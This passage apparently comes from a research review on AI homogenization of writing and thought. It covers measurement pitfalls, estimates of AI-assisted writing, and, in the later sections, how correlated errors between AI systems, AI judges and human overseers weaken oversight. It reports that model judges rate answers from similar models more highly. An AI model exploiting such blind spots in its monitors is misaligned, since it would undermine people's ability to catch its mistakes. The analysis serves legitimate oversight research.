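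Fengming Liu had made this mistake in an earlier study of two political forums. The study used DeBERTa and found that conservatives' comments had become unexpectedly similar after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about the same length. Similarity fell as the comments got shorter and levelled off when their length did. The analysis compared similarity with a continuation of the earlier decline, so the levelling off looked like a rise.

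Liu and Shu checked this by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any year and either political side. The replacements couldn't show any real convergence, yet they reproduced 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. Answers on two technical forums of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange became longer after ChatGPT, and the same method wrongly indicated that they had become more alike.

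Liu and Shu then assessed 31 published studies and preprints for the risk that text length had distorted their results. They found this risk in 4 of the 19 that compared groups at one time and 6 of the 12 that followed texts over time. One study at risk was an essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, which used an unsuitable encoder to compare groups whose essays differed in length. Its findings about brain activity don't depend on that comparison. Studies of admissions essays, online reviews and petitions were also at risk.

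The evidence from experiments is more reliable. Random assignment gives writers in each group the same task, and none of the one-time comparisons using a purpose-built encoder was rated at risk. Liu and Shu also reanalysed Doshi and Hauser's 293 stories with all three encoders and found that the AI-assisted ones were still more alike. But the AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer, and when they controlled for length using DeBERTa, the effect was only 0.21 standard deviations (p = 0.06). Length may therefore explain part of the original result.

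A common correction is to subtract the average embedding from every text and then stretch each remainder back to length 1, but this can create a new error. When Liu and Shu did this to the stories, the effect reversed, and the AI-assisted stories appeared more varied. For example, two AI-assisted stories that lay 0.1 on either side of the average would be nearly identical, but after the correction they would point in opposite directions and get the lowest possible similarity. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts of similar length and skipping the stretching step.

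Several of the most important recent findings don't depend on average cosine similarity. These include Kim and colleagues' counts of unique arguments, the share of neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial, and the variance in Inoshita and colleagues' structural scores. All three used language models to classify or score the essays, which could introduce other errors, so parts of them are worth repeating with human judges. Fortier and colleagues did use cosine similarity to compare training stages, but their counts of rivers and thieves don't depend on it.

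### After the assistant is gone

Go professionals can't consult an engine during official games, so the narrowing of their corner patterns shows that people can remember an engine's choices and play them unaided. Most writing experiments test people while they still have access to a language model, so they can't show whether writers also retain the model's choices without it.

In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested 61 university students daily for a week and again on day 30. Each day of the first week, the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and proposed solutions to a product-design problem. On day 30 they did only the listing task. Of the 61 students, 31 used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, and everyone worked without it on days 1, 7 and 30. The table gives the average similarity of the students' answers on the listing task.

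| Day | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, nobody uses ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 2–6, one group uses ChatGPT | 0.30–0.48 | 0.45–0.59 |
| 7, nobody uses ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30, nobody uses ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The students produced more creative answers while they had ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues conclude that this advantage disappeared without it, but that the students' answers remained more similar to one another.

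The evidence for a lasting effect is weak, however. The gap was 0.09 to 0.16 during use, 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30. A habit would normally fade, so it is odd that the gap grew over three weeks without the experiment's assistant. But the objects changed between tests, and some may produce more similar answers than others. Another measure in the study, based on how widely the answers varied in meaning, showed no narrowing on day 7 but some on day 30.

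On day 30, the students who had used ChatGPT listed uses in 5.4 categories on average, against 4.3 for the control group. If their lists were also longer, the extra length might have raised the similarity score. The paper's text reports no significant difference in creativity on that day, but one of its tables shows a significant advantage in novelty for the former ChatGPT users. If they answered the follow-up survey at home, some might have used ChatGPT again, which would explain both results.

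De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of a lasting effect in the few studies that later tested people on new tasks, but they told Dolan that this evidence is preliminary. Liu and colleagues studied lists of ideas and product proposals, so their results are weak evidence about whether people keep making the same arguments. A more useful experiment would randomly assign people to write opinion essays with or without a model for several weeks, then have everyone write about new questions under supervision and without help. Researchers could compare the main arguments as Kim and colleagues did. If the former users' arguments overlapped more than the other group's, even on questions they had never discussed with the model, that would be good evidence that the model had changed how they think.

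## Changes in published professional writing

People in writing experiments usually do a short task for a researcher and have little reason to care about the result. Professionals publish under their own names, and many have editors, so they might use language models less or rework the output until little of its sameness is left. Checking this requires measuring both how much published text models helped to write and whether the texts have become more alike. Researchers have much better data on the first.

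### Counting marker words

Few authors say whether they used a language model, but researchers can estimate AI use across many texts by counting "marker words" such as "delve" and "underscore", which models favour and which became much more common after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI was used in at least 14% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The estimate is based on how far the frequency of such words rose above their earlier trend.

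The true share is higher, because a model doesn't use any particular word every time. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for this. Suppose a word appears in a share q of papers and would have appeared in a share h without AI. If β is the share of papers that had AI help, and the word appears in a share m of those, then

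q = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe m, but it can't exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts (q), while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts 33% (h). The 17-point gap is also a minimum for β, but the formula gives a higher one, 0.17/0.67, or 25%. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a long list pushes m close to 1, which brings the minimum close to β.

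By this method, 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025. But Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found that the method attributed AI help to 51% of astronomy papers even when they replaced the marker words with neutral ones such as "galaxy" and "temperature". The typical paper had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word.

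If biomedical papers have grown too, the 89% figure is probably too high. Holzwarth and colleagues also analysed extracts of 255 words, which avoids this problem. In December 2025, they estimated AI help in 68% of extracts from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. Most biomedical papers therefore probably had some AI help by then, though the exact share is uncertain.

Saad and Ting measured how often marker words occurred per word of text and used 392 papers that disclosed AI use to learn what assisted writing looks like. They estimate that 20% of astronomy papers had AI help in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The 2025 figure could be as high as 80%, depending on how ordinary vocabulary would have changed without AI. The 2026 figure relies heavily on the papers that disclosed AI use, because assisted papers used the marker words at only 1.5 times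 the normal rate that year, down from 3.5 times in 2023.

Only 0.81% of the 2025 astronomy papers disclosed AI use. Almost all the disclosures mention grammar, clarity or language editing, so a high estimate of AI use doesn't mean that models wrote the papers.

### Use outside the sciences

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of text that language models had written or substantially changed in several kinds of official and business writing. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI detector on 186,507 newspaper articles. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) gives two estimates for engineering abstracts, which differ because they use different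 methods.

| Type of writing | Period | Estimated AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% of papers | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Astronomy papers | January–June 2026 | 87% of papers | Saad and Ting |
| Engineering abstracts | 2025 | 18.8% or 26.9% of abstracts | *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* |
| Corporate press releases | up to September 2024 | up to 24% of text | Liang and colleagues |
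| United Nations press releases | July–September 2024 | 14% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| Job advertisements by small firms | up to October 2023 | just under 10% of text | Liang and colleagues |
| US newspaper articles | June–September 2025 | 9% of articles | Russell and colleagues |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since a paper with one AI-edited paragraph can count in full in the first two rows but adds very little to a share of text. The older figures are probably too low for today. AI use in press releases seemed to level off at the end of 2023. Liang and colleagues say this could be because everyone who wanted a model already had one, or because AI text had become harder to recognise. The fading markers in astronomy make the second explanation more plausible.

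The detector flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces but only 0.7% of news articles. Outside contributors, including senators and chief executives, wrote many of the flagged opinion pieces.

### Differences in style between texts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, directly tests whether texts have become more alike, which a high rate of AI use doesn't prove. The study covers more than 880,000 texts. Its main historical analysis scores each text for the complexity of its writing and tracks how much the scores vary from month to month. This analysis uses 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch, and 318,490 amateur stories from Reddit.

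The variance trended downward in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. It was already falling among the abstracts, but the decline became almost three times as steep. For the abstracts and the stories, more AI-written text in a given month also helped predict lower variance later, beyond what earlier variance alone predicted.

The evidence for the stories is weaker than it looks, because the model used the previous 20 months of data to predict each month, and a model that flexible can fit a lot of noise when there are only 83 months in total. The news result is weaker still, because AI use didn't significantly predict the variance and most of the estimated drop came immediately when ChatGPT was released. Liang and colleagues found that AI use in other fields took three or four months to rise, so something else probably caused a drop that early.

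Sourati and colleagues also had three models rewrite 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 stories from before ChatGPT's release. The variance in complexity usually fell, in one case by half. It rose only when Llama 3 was asked to correct the abstracts' grammar, and that increase could have been chance. The rewritten texts stayed very close in meaning to the originals, at least by a general similarity score.

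### Forty-four years of CHI papers

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings of CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Authors submitted papers for the 2024 conference in September 2023, so 2024 is the first year in which ChatGPT could have had much influence.

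| Measure | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Reading ease (a higher score is easier) | 29.4 | 22.3 |
| Variety of vocabulary within a paper | 91.4 | 108.6 |
| Reliance on a few repeated words | 95.9 | 83.7 |
| Words per sentence | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Variation in sentence length within a paper | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Passive verbs per 10,000 words | 110.8 | 97.1 |
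| "We", "our" and similar, per 10,000 words | 176.6 | 152.8 |
| Hedges such as "may", per 10,000 words | 95.9 | 97.8 |

The use of hedges and the variation in sentence length barely changed, while every other measure in the table changed more than it had between any earlier pair of consecutive three-year periods. Kosch and colleagues conclude that CHI writing became denser but did not homogenize, mainly because vocabulary became more varied and sentence length still varied about as much as before.

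But these two measures describe variety within a single paper. If every author adopted the same larger vocabulary, each paper would score as more varied while the papers grew more alike. So the result doesn't contradict Sourati and colleagues, who measured differences between texts.

The study has one measure of sameness between papers. The researchers repeatedly drew 25 papers from each year and calculated the share of their four-word phrases that appeared in at least two of them. This share averaged 0.39% from 2009 to 2020, was between 0.42% and 0.45% in every year from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small, started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, and disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest.

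The phrase count is a fairly crude test, however. It treats a phrase that two papers share the same as one that all 25 share. A richer vocabulary should also make accidental matches rarer, which could hide some convergence. A better test would measure how much papers from the same year differ in their use of common words such as "of" and "this". Kosch and colleagues already have these word counts, but used them to compare different years. They found that style changed more between 2016 and 2026 than over any other ten-year span, though style can change a great deal without becoming more uniform.

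They also argue that language models sped up an existing trend rather than started it, because the trends in word length and vocabulary changed between 2021 and 2023. They found the turning points by fitting two straight lines to each measure. If a change starts slowly and accelerates, this method can place the turning point well before most of the change.

That seems to have happened here. Reading ease fell by 4.0 points between 2020 and 2023, then by 9.7 points over the next three years. Vocabulary variety was slightly lower in 2023 than in 2020, then rose by 40%. The timing fits a large effect of language models better than the study's conclusion suggests. Some of the change may have another cause, since CHI dropped its page limits in 2021 and almost doubled its number of papers between 2023 and 2026, which probably brought in many new authors.

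### Other causes of sameness

Publishers' templates can make papers look alike even if their authors write differently. In the CHI study, a copyright notice appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled for 2020, but in only 6% of papers from 2019. The notice created a false trend in shared phrases until the researchers removed it. Templates also explain much of the sameness in structure. The sequence of introduction, methods, results and discussion was the most common one in the biomedical papers, including those from before ChatGPT.

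Another cause is that most scientists have to publish in English. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of biomedical papers from countries where English isn't the main native language had AI help in 2025, compared with 37% from countries where it is. South Korea had the highest rate, at 85%, and the UK the lowest, at 28%. The two groups of countries also converged in vocabulary. In 2022, 79% of papers from the first group and 92% from the second contained at least one of 251 marker words. By 2025 the figures were 95% and 96%. Part of this convergence was unavoidable because neither figure can exceed 100%, so a count of markers per thousand words would be more informative.

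If a model mostly corrects mistakes and supplies words that an author didn't know, the loss of variety is largely a benefit. But the same edits can remove the author's voice. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess facts about authors from their writing, then tested them on versions that a model had rewritten. The accuracy score for political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The programs' mistakes also skewed toward identifying authors as older people, men and Democrats.

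Researchers could distinguish error correction from loss of voice by studying only experienced authors who are native speakers. Their drafts contain few mistakes, so error correction could not easily explain a drop in variety among those who use AI.

Some writers also try not to sound like AI. CHI papers used "delve" 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Writers may have started deleting the word, but Kosch and colleagues think it more likely that newer models stopped producing it. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 1.23. *Beyond Via* (2026) adds that different models tend to use different words, so vocabulary has changed in more varied ways as the number of models has grown.

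People can also pick up these words without using a model. Kosch and colleagues cite research that found marker words becoming more common in unscripted academic conversation on podcasts. Counts of marker words may therefore overstate how many people use AI. Comparing users with non-users would understate AI's influence, because the non-users' style has changed too.

### When a shared assistant makes writers converge

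Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use a mathematical model to work out when a shared assistant should pull a group of writers together. They describe a writer's style by how often each feature occurs, such as a word or a type of sentence. Let pᵢ be writer i's current style, rᵢ the style that writer prefers, and q the assistant's style. After each use of the assistant,

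new pᵢ = (1 − α)pᵢ + α[(1 − λ)rᵢ + λq]

Here α is how quickly writers adapt, and λ is how strongly they conform to the assistant. With enough use, each writer settles at (1 − λ)rᵢ + λq. If λ is the same for everyone, the difference between writers i and j ends up as

(1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

With λ = 0.8, writers keep only a fifth of the difference between their preferred styles, and with λ = 1 they all write exactly like the assistant. The speed α affects only how quickly their styles converge. On a simple style score, the variance between writers is multiplied by (1 − λ)², so the halving in the strongest of Sourati and colleagues' rewriting tests corresponds to a λ of about 0.3.

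In this model, training new assistants on text that older ones helped to write doesn't make writers any more alike than a fixed assistant would, though people often worry that it will. Retraining moves the assistant's style, q, toward the average of what the writers prefer, but q doesn't appear in the difference between two writers. This assumes that preferences stay the same. If people come to like the style they read most, their preferences, rᵢ, will converge too, and variety will keep falling.

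Personal assistants that learn from each writer's own text can preserve more variety. Letting writers choose among assistants could also help, but only if the assistants differ more than the models in *Artificial Hivemind* did.

The model also explains why writers might conform more than is good for the group. A standard style benefits the author because it makes a paper easier to read and may please reviewers. A distinctive style also has value for other people, but the author has no reason to take that into account. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, and nobody has measured λ in a real profession. Their model also covers only style, and writers who share a style can still disagree.

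### Topics and conclusions

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of topic choice. It covers 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. "AI use" here means research methods such as neural networks, not help with writing. A program trained to recognise such research from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

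The researchers converted each paper into an embedding, drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured roughly how wide a region each batch covered. The AI papers covered a region 4.63% smaller, and the difference appeared in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests more people were working on the same problem separately.

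Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, so they have a strong incentive to keep using it. Hao and colleagues think the narrowing happens mainly because AI methods need a lot of data, which draws researchers toward questions that already have large datasets.

The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers are under 1% of the total, so their direct effect on the overall range of topics must be small. The shared method could also account for some of the 4.63% difference, because abstracts that all mention neural networks will have more similar embeddings even if their subjects are just as varied. Repeating the measurement with the terms for AI methods removed from the abstracts would show how much this matters.

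Most of the papers also came out before ChatGPT, and Hao and colleagues call their results for the period since then preliminary, so their findings are weak evidence about writing assistants. An assistant could narrow topics in a different way, by suggesting the same research questions to everyone who asks.

There is least evidence on whether professionals now argue for the same positions, which none of these studies measured. None covers published novels or legal writing either. Researchers could start with opinion pieces, since Russell and colleagues have already run their detector on 44,803 of them from three national newspapers. Researchers could group these pieces by question and count the unique main arguments, as Kim and colleagues did for invited debates. If flagged pieces repeated one another more than unflagged pieces on the same question, that would suggest that the sameness found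 in the laboratory extends to published arguments. But the detector flagged only about 430 pieces, so few questions would have enough flagged pieces to compare.

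## How shared errors weaken human oversight of AI

An overseer is independent if their judgement of an AI system's output does not come from that system or a similar one. Experts who learned from the system are less independent and may approve its mistakes.

Homogenization weakens oversight only if experts adopt a system's judgements, as Go professionals did when they settled on a few corner sequences (joseki) that engines favour. Some of those judgements must also be wrong, and the experts must repeat the mistakes when they check the system. Other overseers must miss the mistakes too, perhaps because they learned from the same system.

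### The arithmetic of independent checking

Suppose an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a checker spots 80% of the errors that the checker doesn't share. An independent checker, who shares none of the errors, catches 40. A checker who learned from the system and shares half its errors catches 20, because 25 of the wrong answers look right to them and they spot 80% of the other 25.

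| | Independent checker | Checker who shares half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 | 30 |
| Agreement with the system | 96% | 98% |
| Errors among approved answers | 1.0% | 3.1% |

The second checker lets through three times as many wrong answers but agrees with the system more often. An employer who doesn't know the right answers could easily take the higher agreement as a sign that both are reliable.

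Learning from the system might also make a checker better at spotting the errors they don't share. If f is the fraction of the system's errors that the checker shares, and d is the chance of spotting each of the others, the checker catches

50 × (1 − f) × d

A checker who shares none of the AI's 50 errors but detects only half of them catches 25. If studying with the AI raises the checker's detection rate to 90% for the errors they don't share, they catch more than before as long as they share less than 44% of the errors. But a checker who already catches 80% would do worse after coming to share half the errors, because even perfect detection of the rest would catch only 25. So AI training is more likely to help weak checkers and harm strong ones.

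Adding more checkers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose n judges each score an answer and someone averages the scores. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

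m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, ten judges are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones at ρ = 0.3 and 1.6 at ρ = 0.6. The equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 even a thousand judges are equivalent to only 3.3.

Accuracy matters as well as correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second a share p₂, they both accept

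p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is what correlation adds. Two checkers who each accept 20% of false claims, with uncorrelated errors, will both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If studying with an AI halves their error rates to 10% but leaves their errors with a correlation of 0.6, that figure rises to 6.4%, so more false claims get past the pair even though each checker has improved.

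If the original pair's errors had already had a correlation of 0.3, false claims would have got past both people 8.8% of the time, and the same training would have improved oversight. The effect of AI training on oversight depends partly on how much people's mistakes overlapped beforehand.

### Language models as judges of other models

The best measurements of correlated errors come from studies of language models, because researchers can run many models on the same questions. Developers often use one model to grade or monitor another, since human checkers are slow and expensive.

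Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are, allowing for the fact that accurate models agree more often by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Nine models then judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against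 41%).

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. This is a bad sign for oversight, because people are more likely to rely on AI judges as models' mistakes become harder to spot. However, the similarity score is calculated as if independent models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, independent models may choose the same one, and some of the measured similarity would then come from the questions.

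Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the panel formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% Kohli predicted for independent judges. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%.

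Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which implies an error correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli also drew the human answers at random from a common pool, so the estimate can't show whether people with the same training make the same mistakes.

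Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and compared them in pairs. With one method, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. If this carries over to people, two overseers who learned from different companies' assistants may be less independent than they seem.

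Asking a model about a claim and its opposite can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. But the test misses a model that rejects the first claim and accepts the second, because those answers are consistent.

### People who see the system's answer

People can come to share a system's error by seeing its answer before forming their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 in the main test wrong, so the drop would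 probably be smaller with a real system.

People working with an AI system may also miss what it misses. In a study of ten breast-screening readers, the median reader found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when working alone, but only 39% when working with it. Sánchez treats this as an early signal because the study was small and deliberately included many errors.

In another experiment in the review, the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. But one AI system can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors, whereas human advisers often disagree with one another.

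Fact-checking experiments show a similar problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who saw a model's judgement, evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted people on the claims the model got wrong. Showing people only search results, or a debate, avoided this harm but didn't help them.

An AI system's help can raise people's overall accuracy while adding little on the items the system gets wrong, where oversight is needed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where a model had low confidence. Showing them the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall. The gain was 17.4 points on the 46 items the model got right, but only 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong, and that smaller gain could have been chance.

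*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing default judgments, which courts usually issue when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers who used the AI followed some of its incorrect recommendations but caught most of them, and its help made them more accurate. People working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement they had to check. Keeping these reviewers away from the AI would have made them more independent but probably less useful.

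People don't always trust AI too much. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors who had it hadn't simply adopted its judgement.

### Errors that remain without the system

All these experiments tested people while they could see the system's output. For homogenization, it matters more whether people keep making its errors afterwards. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments on a simulated medical diagnosis task. People who had worked with a biased AI made the same errors when they later did the task without it.

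A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, measured how often people repeated an AI's mistake after they stopped using it. The AI gave wrong advice on one type of tissue sample. People classified ten samples of that type with the AI's help, then five more on their own. Warning them about AI errors made them repeat the mistake less often.

This is the most direct evidence that people can take on a system's particular errors. Nobody in these experiments was checking an AI, but a person who would put a sample in the wrong category will probably approve an AI's decision to do the same. The effect might not be as strong among experts. People in a short laboratory task can reasonably copy the AI if they have no other way to learn the right answer. A Go professional who memorises a bad joseki may discover the mistake by losing games with it, but someone who checks an AI's essays or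 research plans may never get such clear feedback.

No study of games or writing appears to have directly measured whether people who learn from an AI get worse at catching its mistakes. The Go research measured which corner patterns professionals used but didn't test whether they notice when an engine misjudges one. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that homogenization should be a central concern of AI safety, but it mainly discusses the lack of variety in models' output and the harm this does to minorities.

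People also made correlated mistakes long before they had AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises this as an objection to relying on human oversight, citing research in which teams working independently still made correlated mistakes, possibly because some inputs are hard for everyone. It replies that a checker's errors mainly need to differ from the system's, and that people and models learn in different ways from different data. The ring-shaped groups in Go support this reply, since people could see a danger that KataGo missed. The reply weakens as people learn more from models, although many of the people who understood that danger had probably studied with engines too.

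Even a checker who shares few errors with an AI system can put too much weight on agreeing with it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies "correlation neglect", in which people treat the AI's evidence and their own as separate when the two overlap. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers. If their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If the person's opinion came entirely from the AI, their agreement adds no information, and they are right only 80% of the time. A person who neglects the overlap will be 94% confident in both cases.

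*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses such a model to show that a more capable AI can make a team less accurate, depending on how its evidence overlaps with the person's and how the person combines the two. In the study's data, AI help raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. So people who count some evidence twice may still trust the AI too little overall.

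### Lost skill and shared error

People who rely on AI may also lose skill without picking up any of its errors, which affects oversight differently. If an AI misses 10 of 100 polyps, a doctor who is out of practice and misses 30 at random will also miss about three of those ten. A second doctor who misses only 15 is much better when working alone, but is a worse check on the AI if those 15 include eight of the ten it missed.

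The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI routinely. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

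The study was not randomised, so a change in patients, the season or an existing trend could explain some or all of the decline. Doctors might also have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving patients less likely to have them for the unassisted procedures. Three months is too short to tell whether any loss of skill would last.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

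| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after AI once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But the two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a modest loss of skill would be consistent with both. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For polyps among Norway's experienced doctors, the figure was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12).

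The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial could also have missed some loss of skill at finding small polyps, because it left out those under 5 mm, and an earlier trial found that much of AI's benefit came from small adenomas.

AI might even help doctors who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own procedures than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so individual differences could easily account for the result.

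None of the colonoscopy studies shows whether doctors started missing the same polyps as the AI. To test this, researchers could run the AI on recordings of unassisted procedures and have doctors who had never used it look for polyps that both the AI and the original doctor missed. If the original doctors mostly missed polyps that the AI flagged, lost attention would be the more likely problem, but if their misses increasingly matched the AI's, that would point to shared error.

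### When agreement is harmless

Agreement weakens oversight only when people and the system agree on something false. Go professionals who have given up a mistaken view of the early 3-3 invasion now agree with one another more, and they judge the game better as a result. A person who knows very little can't check the system, even though they are independent of it.

In breast screening, less human checking can still lead to better results. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two people read each scan. Readers detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and their workload fell by 44%. Both methods correctly cleared the same proportion of healthy women. The readers probably shared some of the AI's errors, but the AI helped them find more cancers than it caused them to miss.

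Some checks in mathematics don't depend on human judgement. A program such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so the check would work even if all mathematicians had learned the same taste from the same AI. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls AI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow a best case for this kind of checking, because mathematicians had examined the problem statement for decades and it was easy to translate into Lean.

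People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean. Kruer argues that for most work, writing a precise enough specification is the hard part. He says a typical processor project has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. If those engineers learned from an AI to overlook some requirement, they might leave it out of the specification, and a faulty design would then pass even a perfect proof checker.

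Much other work has no specification that a machine could check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported a similar gap in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

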